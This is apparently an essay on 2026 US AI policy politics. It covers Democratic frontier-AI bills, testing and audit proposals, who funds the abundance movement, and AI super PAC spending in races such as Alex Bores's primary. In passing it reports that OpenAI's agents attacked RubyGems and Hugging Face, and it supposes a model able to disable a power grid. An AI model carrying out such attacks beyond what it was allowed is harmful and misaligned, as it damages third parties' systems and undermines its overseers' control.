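Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that Democrats panicked, in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect. They say mass panic is the most hostile setting for sound public policy, and ask why lawmakers don't use the laws they already have. They also suspect the companies' motives, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money very quickly and a slowdown might suit them financially. They see "cartelization" in Amodei's wish for the largest companies to be allowed to coordinate, and in signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body.

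Their suspicion of the standards body is sound. If three companies agree to slow down together, they may also find it easier to avoid competing on price or to write standards that newcomers can't meet. According to King & Spalding, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed a similar body with the industry, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers. Democrats who want companies to slow down should prefer a public rule, which courts and voters can review.

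The complaint about panic fits the week after Coxon's resignation better than the main bills. Warner and Trahan had already introduced theirs in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a supporter's essay on the forum LessWrong, credits the Frontier Act's sponsors with carefully revising the June draft for seven weeks.

Existing law can punish some of the harm. A company that breaks into another's computers may face a lawsuit, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about safety. But most of these remedies come after the damage is done. Lieu argues that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed the problem with using existing law to prevent harm. Officials had to improvise with a trade rule that defined no thresholds and gave them no option between doing nothing and shutting the models down worldwide.

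Wimbish and Dayen themselves supply another reason for a new law. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before attacking Hugging Face. The report came out in September, about four months after the RubyGems attack. No federal law for frontier AI required OpenAI to tell the government once it knew about the attack. Earlier disclosure might have led officials or the company to tighten the tests before the Hugging Face attack in July.

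### Are these plans too weak?

Other critics think centrist Democrats ask for too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a rule is only as good as the checks on compliance. There is no established market of private auditors, so the group wants the government to do the checking first. Government-approved auditors could gradually take over, but officials would have to keep their own authority to act.

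The White House accord does badly by that standard because it gives six companies until December 31 to hire auditors from a market that barely exists. Warner's bill does better because the government would run the tests. Even so, if the NSA found on day 10 that a model could disable a regional power grid, it could warn the company and the utilities, but the company could still release the model on day 22.

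Warner could reply that few companies would ignore such a warning, since the public would eventually find out and the lawsuits would be enormous. That is probably true for a danger as obvious as a disabled power grid, but the argument is weaker if the test results are ambiguous and a rival is about to release a similar model.

Congress could solve much of this problem by combining the bills. Warner's tests could give the commerce secretary the evidence to use the Frontier Act's emergency power, and that power would give companies a reason to take the NSA's guidance seriously. The emergency power also covers models that companies use only internally, but Warner's testing requirement doesn't. Amodei's proposal would cover those models with a risk assessment when training or internal use begins, and Democrats could add that assessment without creating a license.

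### What Democrats can do in 2027

Trump can veto any of these bills, but Democrats can act in other ways without him. Gioino explains that their strongest powers are hearings, subpoenas, confirmations and the budget. Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has joked about how many subpoenas Democrats will issue.

Subpoenas would be most useful for obtaining documents the public has never seen, such as incident logs and internal test results. A hearing where members just berate a chief executive would produce very little. Each chamber could also create a select committee without the other's approval.

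Baird wants a bipartisan commission of officials and private experts, like the ones that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. She thinks it could build agreement quickly, but the September 11 commission took about 20 months to report, which is a long time at the current pace of AI. A commission would be useful for long-term planning, but it isn't a good reason to postpone incident reporting.

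Some smaller bills already have supporters in both parties. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers who report dangers, and the AI LEAD Act would let people sue in federal court over harmful AI products. Democrats could also put Warner's proposal into the annual intelligence bill, which Trump would find harder to veto because it also authorizes the intelligence agencies. The proposal amends a section on the NSA's AI Security Center that Congress passed in the intelligence bill for 2025, as part of a larger defense bill.

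The White House accord makes the bargaining easier because six leading companies will find it difficult to call outside audits unworkable after promising Trump that they would hire auditors. Democrats could begin with a bill that makes those promises compulsory and penalizes companies that break them. If Trump opposed the bill, he would have to explain why he objected to his own terms.

He can also use the accord as an excuse to sign nothing, by saying that the companies are already doing the work. The auditors' first findings will affect how convincing that sounds. The companies' deadline for hiring the auditors is three days before the new Congress meets, so committees can start asking in January who the auditors are, what they are allowed to see and whether they will publish what they find.

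## Does technology-industry money explain these positions?

Critics on the left think technology-industry money explains these positions. Regunberg counts technology among the industries that promote abundance to turn voters' anger away from billionaires. The Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies and data-center owners stand to gain from the reforms the movement wants. Together, the critics claim that technology donors fund abundance groups and centrist campaigns and get lighter AI rules in return. Much of the funding is easy to document, but it is harder to show that the money changed anyone's position on AI.

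### Who pays for the abundance movement

On March 11, 2025, a week before Klein and Thompson's book came out, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, announced an Abundance and Growth Fund. The fund would spend at least $120 million over three years on causes such as housing, scientific research and the abundance movement itself. According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025), $60 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and other private funders matched it. Patrick Collison of Stripe also contributed, but the announcement doesn't give the amount. The New Republic reports that he provided half of the money, which appears to be a mistake. The error may come from Philanthropy News Digest's *Open Philanthropy launches $120 million fund to promote abundance*,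 which described "matching support" from Collison and other donors.

The correction barely weakens the critics' case, since Moskovitz and Collison both made their fortunes in technology. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, said in reply to comments on its forum post about the fund that Good Ventures' own spending in these areas would rise only from about $15 million to $20 million a year. Most of the growth therefore came from the other donors, and Collison is the only one Open Philanthropy named.

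A much larger figure appeared in June 2026, when The American Prospect published leaked fundraising memos from the Abundance Network, which organizes local chapters in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle. According to one memo, billionaires had committed $260 million a year to the wider movement: $120 million from John Arnold, a former hedge fund manager, $100 million from Steve Ballmer, formerly of Microsoft, and $40 million from Moskovitz. Zack Rosen, the network's co-founder, confirmed that the memos were real but said that the total was an estimate, that Arnold's figure was wrong, and that actual grants were probably closer to $40 million. Fundraisers have a reason to exaggerate how much other donors are giving, so the lower number is more believable. It may be too low, though, because Coefficient Giving's fund alone averages $40 million a year, and a separate $120 million fund for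 improving government adds $20 million a year for six years.

According to the memos, four technology founders, including Collison, Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg, supply more than 80 percent of the funding for California YIMBY, the state's best-known pro-housing group, though the memos are better evidence of who gives than of how much.

The Abundance 2025 conference also had industry backing. Its sponsors included Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose funders include OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, The New Republic reports. An Nvidia policy director spoke, as did Dean Ball, an author of President Trump's AI Action Plan. Judging by the schedule, AI got about as much time as housing. But an environmental think tank, the Breakthrough Institute, organized the event, with the head of the Foundation for American Innovation as co-chair. Good Ventures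 lists a $50,000 grant toward the conference, a small sum for a two-day meeting of more than 600 people.

WelcomeFest, a gathering of centrist Democrats, took up abundance as a theme in June 2025. Its cosponsors included the New Democrat Coalition and the Blue Dogs. Donors to the group behind it included LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, heirs to the Walmart fortune and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Who's Behind Abundance Coachella?* (2025).

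### Cheri Bustos and Next American Era

Cheri Bustos is the most direct link critics cite between an AI company and an abundance group. She represented Illinois in the House and once led House Democrats' campaign committee. After leaving Congress in 2023, she joined the lobbying firm Mercury, where her clients included OpenAI and the software company Oracle. In February 2026 Axios reported that she would lead Next American Era, a new nonprofit promoting "pro-growth," deregulatory policies in line with the abundance movement.

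The New Republic's figures for these clients, more than $11 million for Oracle and just under $3 million for OpenAI, are each company's total lobbying spending in 2025, so they do not show what either one paid Bustos or her firm. Next American Era is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that generally does not have to name its donors, and nobody has shown that OpenAI or Oracle funds it.

Bustos's move is a fair reason for suspicion, because a lobbyist learns to see problems as her clients do and may want their business again. But she was a moderate before she had these clients, and an agenda of growth and deregulation could lead to several different positions on frontier AI. A campaign by her group against a safety bill that OpenAI opposed would be stronger evidence that industry money explains its positions.

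### The movement's replies

Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, who helped organize the conference, denied in his speech there that abundance was "astroturfed," meaning that donors had disguised it as a popular cause. "We were not herded and orchestrated: we found each other," Trembath (2025) said. He pointed out that many of the groups were older than the movement. His own institute was almost twenty years old, and housing activists had been working for more than a decade.

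He is right about the dates, but donors were there early too. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls making small grants to pro-housing groups in the mid-2010s, when almost no organizers were working on the problem. Those grants made his organization the young movement's biggest funder. The activists believed in their cause before anyone paid them, but they might have remained a handful of volunteers without the money.

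Another reply is that the coalition is too broad to serve one industry. *Abundance Is a Bipartisan Project* (Barro, 2025) describes a conference produced by center-left and center-right groups that wanted more housing and energy but disagreed about much else. Representative Scott Peters appeared there with a Republican colleague to discuss energy permits. Henry Burke of the Revolving Door Project criticizes this breadth. In *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), he says most abundance supporters are comfortable sharing a movement with groups funded by "big tech figures, oil barons, and committed Trump supporters." His criticism concerns whom these supporters associate with and does not establish what any of them received in return.

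A spokesperson for the *New York Times*, which employs Ezra Klein, told The American Prospect that he had no paid or official relationship with the Abundance Network and had spoken at its events for free.

The critics' evidence is mostly about energy. The Revolving Door Project has collected quotations from abundance writers, think tanks and donors, and nearly all of those that mention AI policy call for more power plants, faster permits or more data centers. None opposes safety duties for frontier developers. The New Republic gives a better example, the Abundance Institute, which encouraged the White House to preempt all state AI regulation by executive order.

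### The same funder pays for AI safety

Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI safety than on abundance. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, nearly three times what the abundance fund promised over three years. The grants include more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

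The organization made its first AI safety grants in 2015, according to Berger's letter, and began supporting housing reform the same year. Moskovitz also paid many people to argue for stricter rules on AI companies, which makes it less likely that he funded abundance groups to win lighter ones.

The two programs have begun to share staff. Coefficient Giving, a founding donor of the Institute for Progress, recently hired Caleb Watney, one of the think tank's founders, to lead its AI policy work in Washington. A critic could say that a technology optimist now runs the safety program, and an AI company could complain that a safety funder has hired one of the best-connected people in the abundance movement. Both would be assuming that Watney's employer decides what he thinks.

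Funding for AI safety is also tied to the industry. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and much of it would presumably come from people who got rich at AI companies. Some of these donors would profit if strict rules kept smaller competitors out. So anyone who dismisses an argument for lighter rules because of its funding has to treat arguments for stricter rules the same way.

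### Leading the Future and Public First

Campaign money is much more plainly meant to influence AI regulation. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. Leading the Future, the largest one devoted to AI, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the spending as an effort to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push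 them.

The network has an arm for each party. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, backed two former members of Congress, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois primaries. By late June the network had taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, began a few months later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it pay for elections. The condition matters less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns.

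The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then spent more cautiously in the general election. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, although it had reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Most of its general-election money went to candidates in safe seats. Donating to a certain winner cannot change the result, but it may get the donor a friendly hearing afterwards.

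Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races also lost, so a bad year for Republicans explains much of the record. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

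### Alex Bores in New York's 12th District

Two-fifths of the networks' primary spending went to one Democratic contest in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for an open House seat. Bores said in *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, that his industry opponents had publicly said they wanted to make an example of him so that other politicians would avoid supporting AI regulation.

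Leading the Future's ads against Bores were about immigration. He had worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, and the ads accused him of getting rich from technology that powered deportations by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bores says he worked on civilian agencies' projects, such as tracking epidemics and staffing veterans' hospitals. Klein said that Bores had worked for Palantir but that the rest of the attack was not true. He also pointed out that Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was helping to pay for ads that condemned Bores for working there.

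The choice of message suggests that Leading the Future did not expect Manhattan Democrats to vote against someone for regulating AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. The article also cites an NBC News poll in which 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so an honest advertisement about the RAISE Act might have helped Bores.

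Estimates of the spending differ because reporters counted different groups.

| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge: the two networks | Not separated | Not separated | $21.3 million |
| Stan: the two networks | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| Rogelberg: all AI-related super PACs | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |

By the widest count, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Bores still lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 85 percent of votes counted, Lasher had 39 percent to Bores's 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had been the favorite. He was the retiring congressman's chosen successor and was backed by $10 million from Bloomberg.

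Bores lost by four points, so the $8 million of attacks on him could have changed the result. But without those attacks, safety groups would probably have spent much less supporting him, and far fewer people would have heard of him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that he said in his concession speech he had not entered the race to make a point about AI. He later told Sledge that the spending had served to "elevate the issue."

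Leading the Future gained very little in policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules. On election night he told both companies that he would not take his cues from either. Adam Kovacevich, who leads Chamber of Progress, thinks Public First also missed its goal, which was to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. AI companies fund his association, but his judgment is equally unflattering to both sides.

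Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, it should have made Democrats more reluctant to write AI bills after June 23, yet Mark Warner, Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan all introduced bills within a month. The spending may still have had some effect on them, but the Hugging Face attack had become public in the meantime and gave them a strong reason to act. State legislators were probably easier to frighten than a senator with a national profile, and nobody can count the ones who decided not to write a bill.

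### Did donors buy these positions or choose people who held them?

If donations bought a position, the recipient should have adopted it, or at least moved toward the donor's view, after receiving the money. If donors looked for people who already agreed with them, the recipients should have held those views before the donations.

Klein and Thompson had both published the core of their abundance argument by 2022, before the $120 million fund was created in 2025. Klein's wish to reconcile liberals with technology would naturally have appealed to technology donors. Much the same is true of Jared Polis, who knew the industry's complaints firsthand because he had been a technology entrepreneur.

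Leading the Future cannot explain the campaign against SB 1047, because members of Congress asked for a veto a year before the group existed. But technology companies and their employees had donated to Silicon Valley politicians long before that. A proper test of those donations' influence would compare the contributions each member received with that member's votes over many years, including votes on which the industry's interests differed from the district's. Such votes would be hard to find, since a representative from San Jose has good reason to protect technology jobs even without donations from the industry.

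Most changes of position don't fit the critics' claim. Thompson sounded more worried about AI in September 2026, after the money arrived, than he had in early 2025. Ro Khanna went from opposing a safety bill to proposing licenses. Trahan went from supporting a federal limit on how strict state rules could be to supporting a federal minimum that states could exceed, although Leading the Future had spent tens of millions of dollars to promote a national rulebook.

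Kathy Hochul's weakening of the RAISE Act is the critics' best example. Leading the Future started two months after New York's legislature passed the strict version of the bill and four months before Hochul had it weakened. The timing is what one would expect if the industry had scared her, but she may simply have wanted to match SB 53, which California enacted during those four months. Records of whom she met that fall and what they asked for would be more informative than the dates.

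Recipients of the same money also disagree with one another. The New Republic reports that Collison, Arnold and Open Philanthropy all helped fund *The Argument*, the magazine that published Kelsey Piper's warning about losing control of AI. The Abundance Network, which ran on technology money, says in its memo that it built its San Francisco operation with Scott Wiener's political team. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill that much of the industry wanted to defeat.

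The donors are just as divided.

| Donor | Abundance or centrist causes | AI policy and campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $60 million for the abundance fund | Largest funders of Coefficient Giving, which pays for AI safety research |
| Michael Bloomberg | Abundance Network and the group behind WelcomeFest | $10 million in support of Lasher, who campaigned on AI safety |
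| Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency firm Ripple | Abundance Network | A super PAC that supported Bores |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their firm helps fund Chamber of Progress, a conference sponsor | $25 million each to Leading the Future |

Klein sided with Bores's supporters in the argument over money. On his show in April 2026, he said he did not want to live in a world where an industry could raise enough money to destroy anyone who might regulate it. Andreessen, whose 2020 essay on building had inspired one of Klein's early columns on the subject, was paying for the campaign Klein was attacking.

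Money is a much better explanation for which ideas people hear. Even without changing any writer's mind, donors can pay for conferences, magazines and think tank staff. A congressional aide with a question about permits might then find far more experts who favor faster permitting than experts who don't. This influence probably helped most with energy and data centers, where technology companies, clean-energy developers and abundance liberals wanted many of the same changes. Arnold joined Meta's board specifically to advise it on powering data centers, and he also funds abundance research. He may sincerely believe in both, but people can reasonably ask whether the two are connected.

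The new Congress will provide a better test of whether industry money explains these positions. Leading the Future helped candidates from both parties win safe seats and has just over $20 million left to spend. If Democrats who had defended state AI laws accept its help and then vote for a federal ceiling, the critics will have the kind of evidence they now lack.
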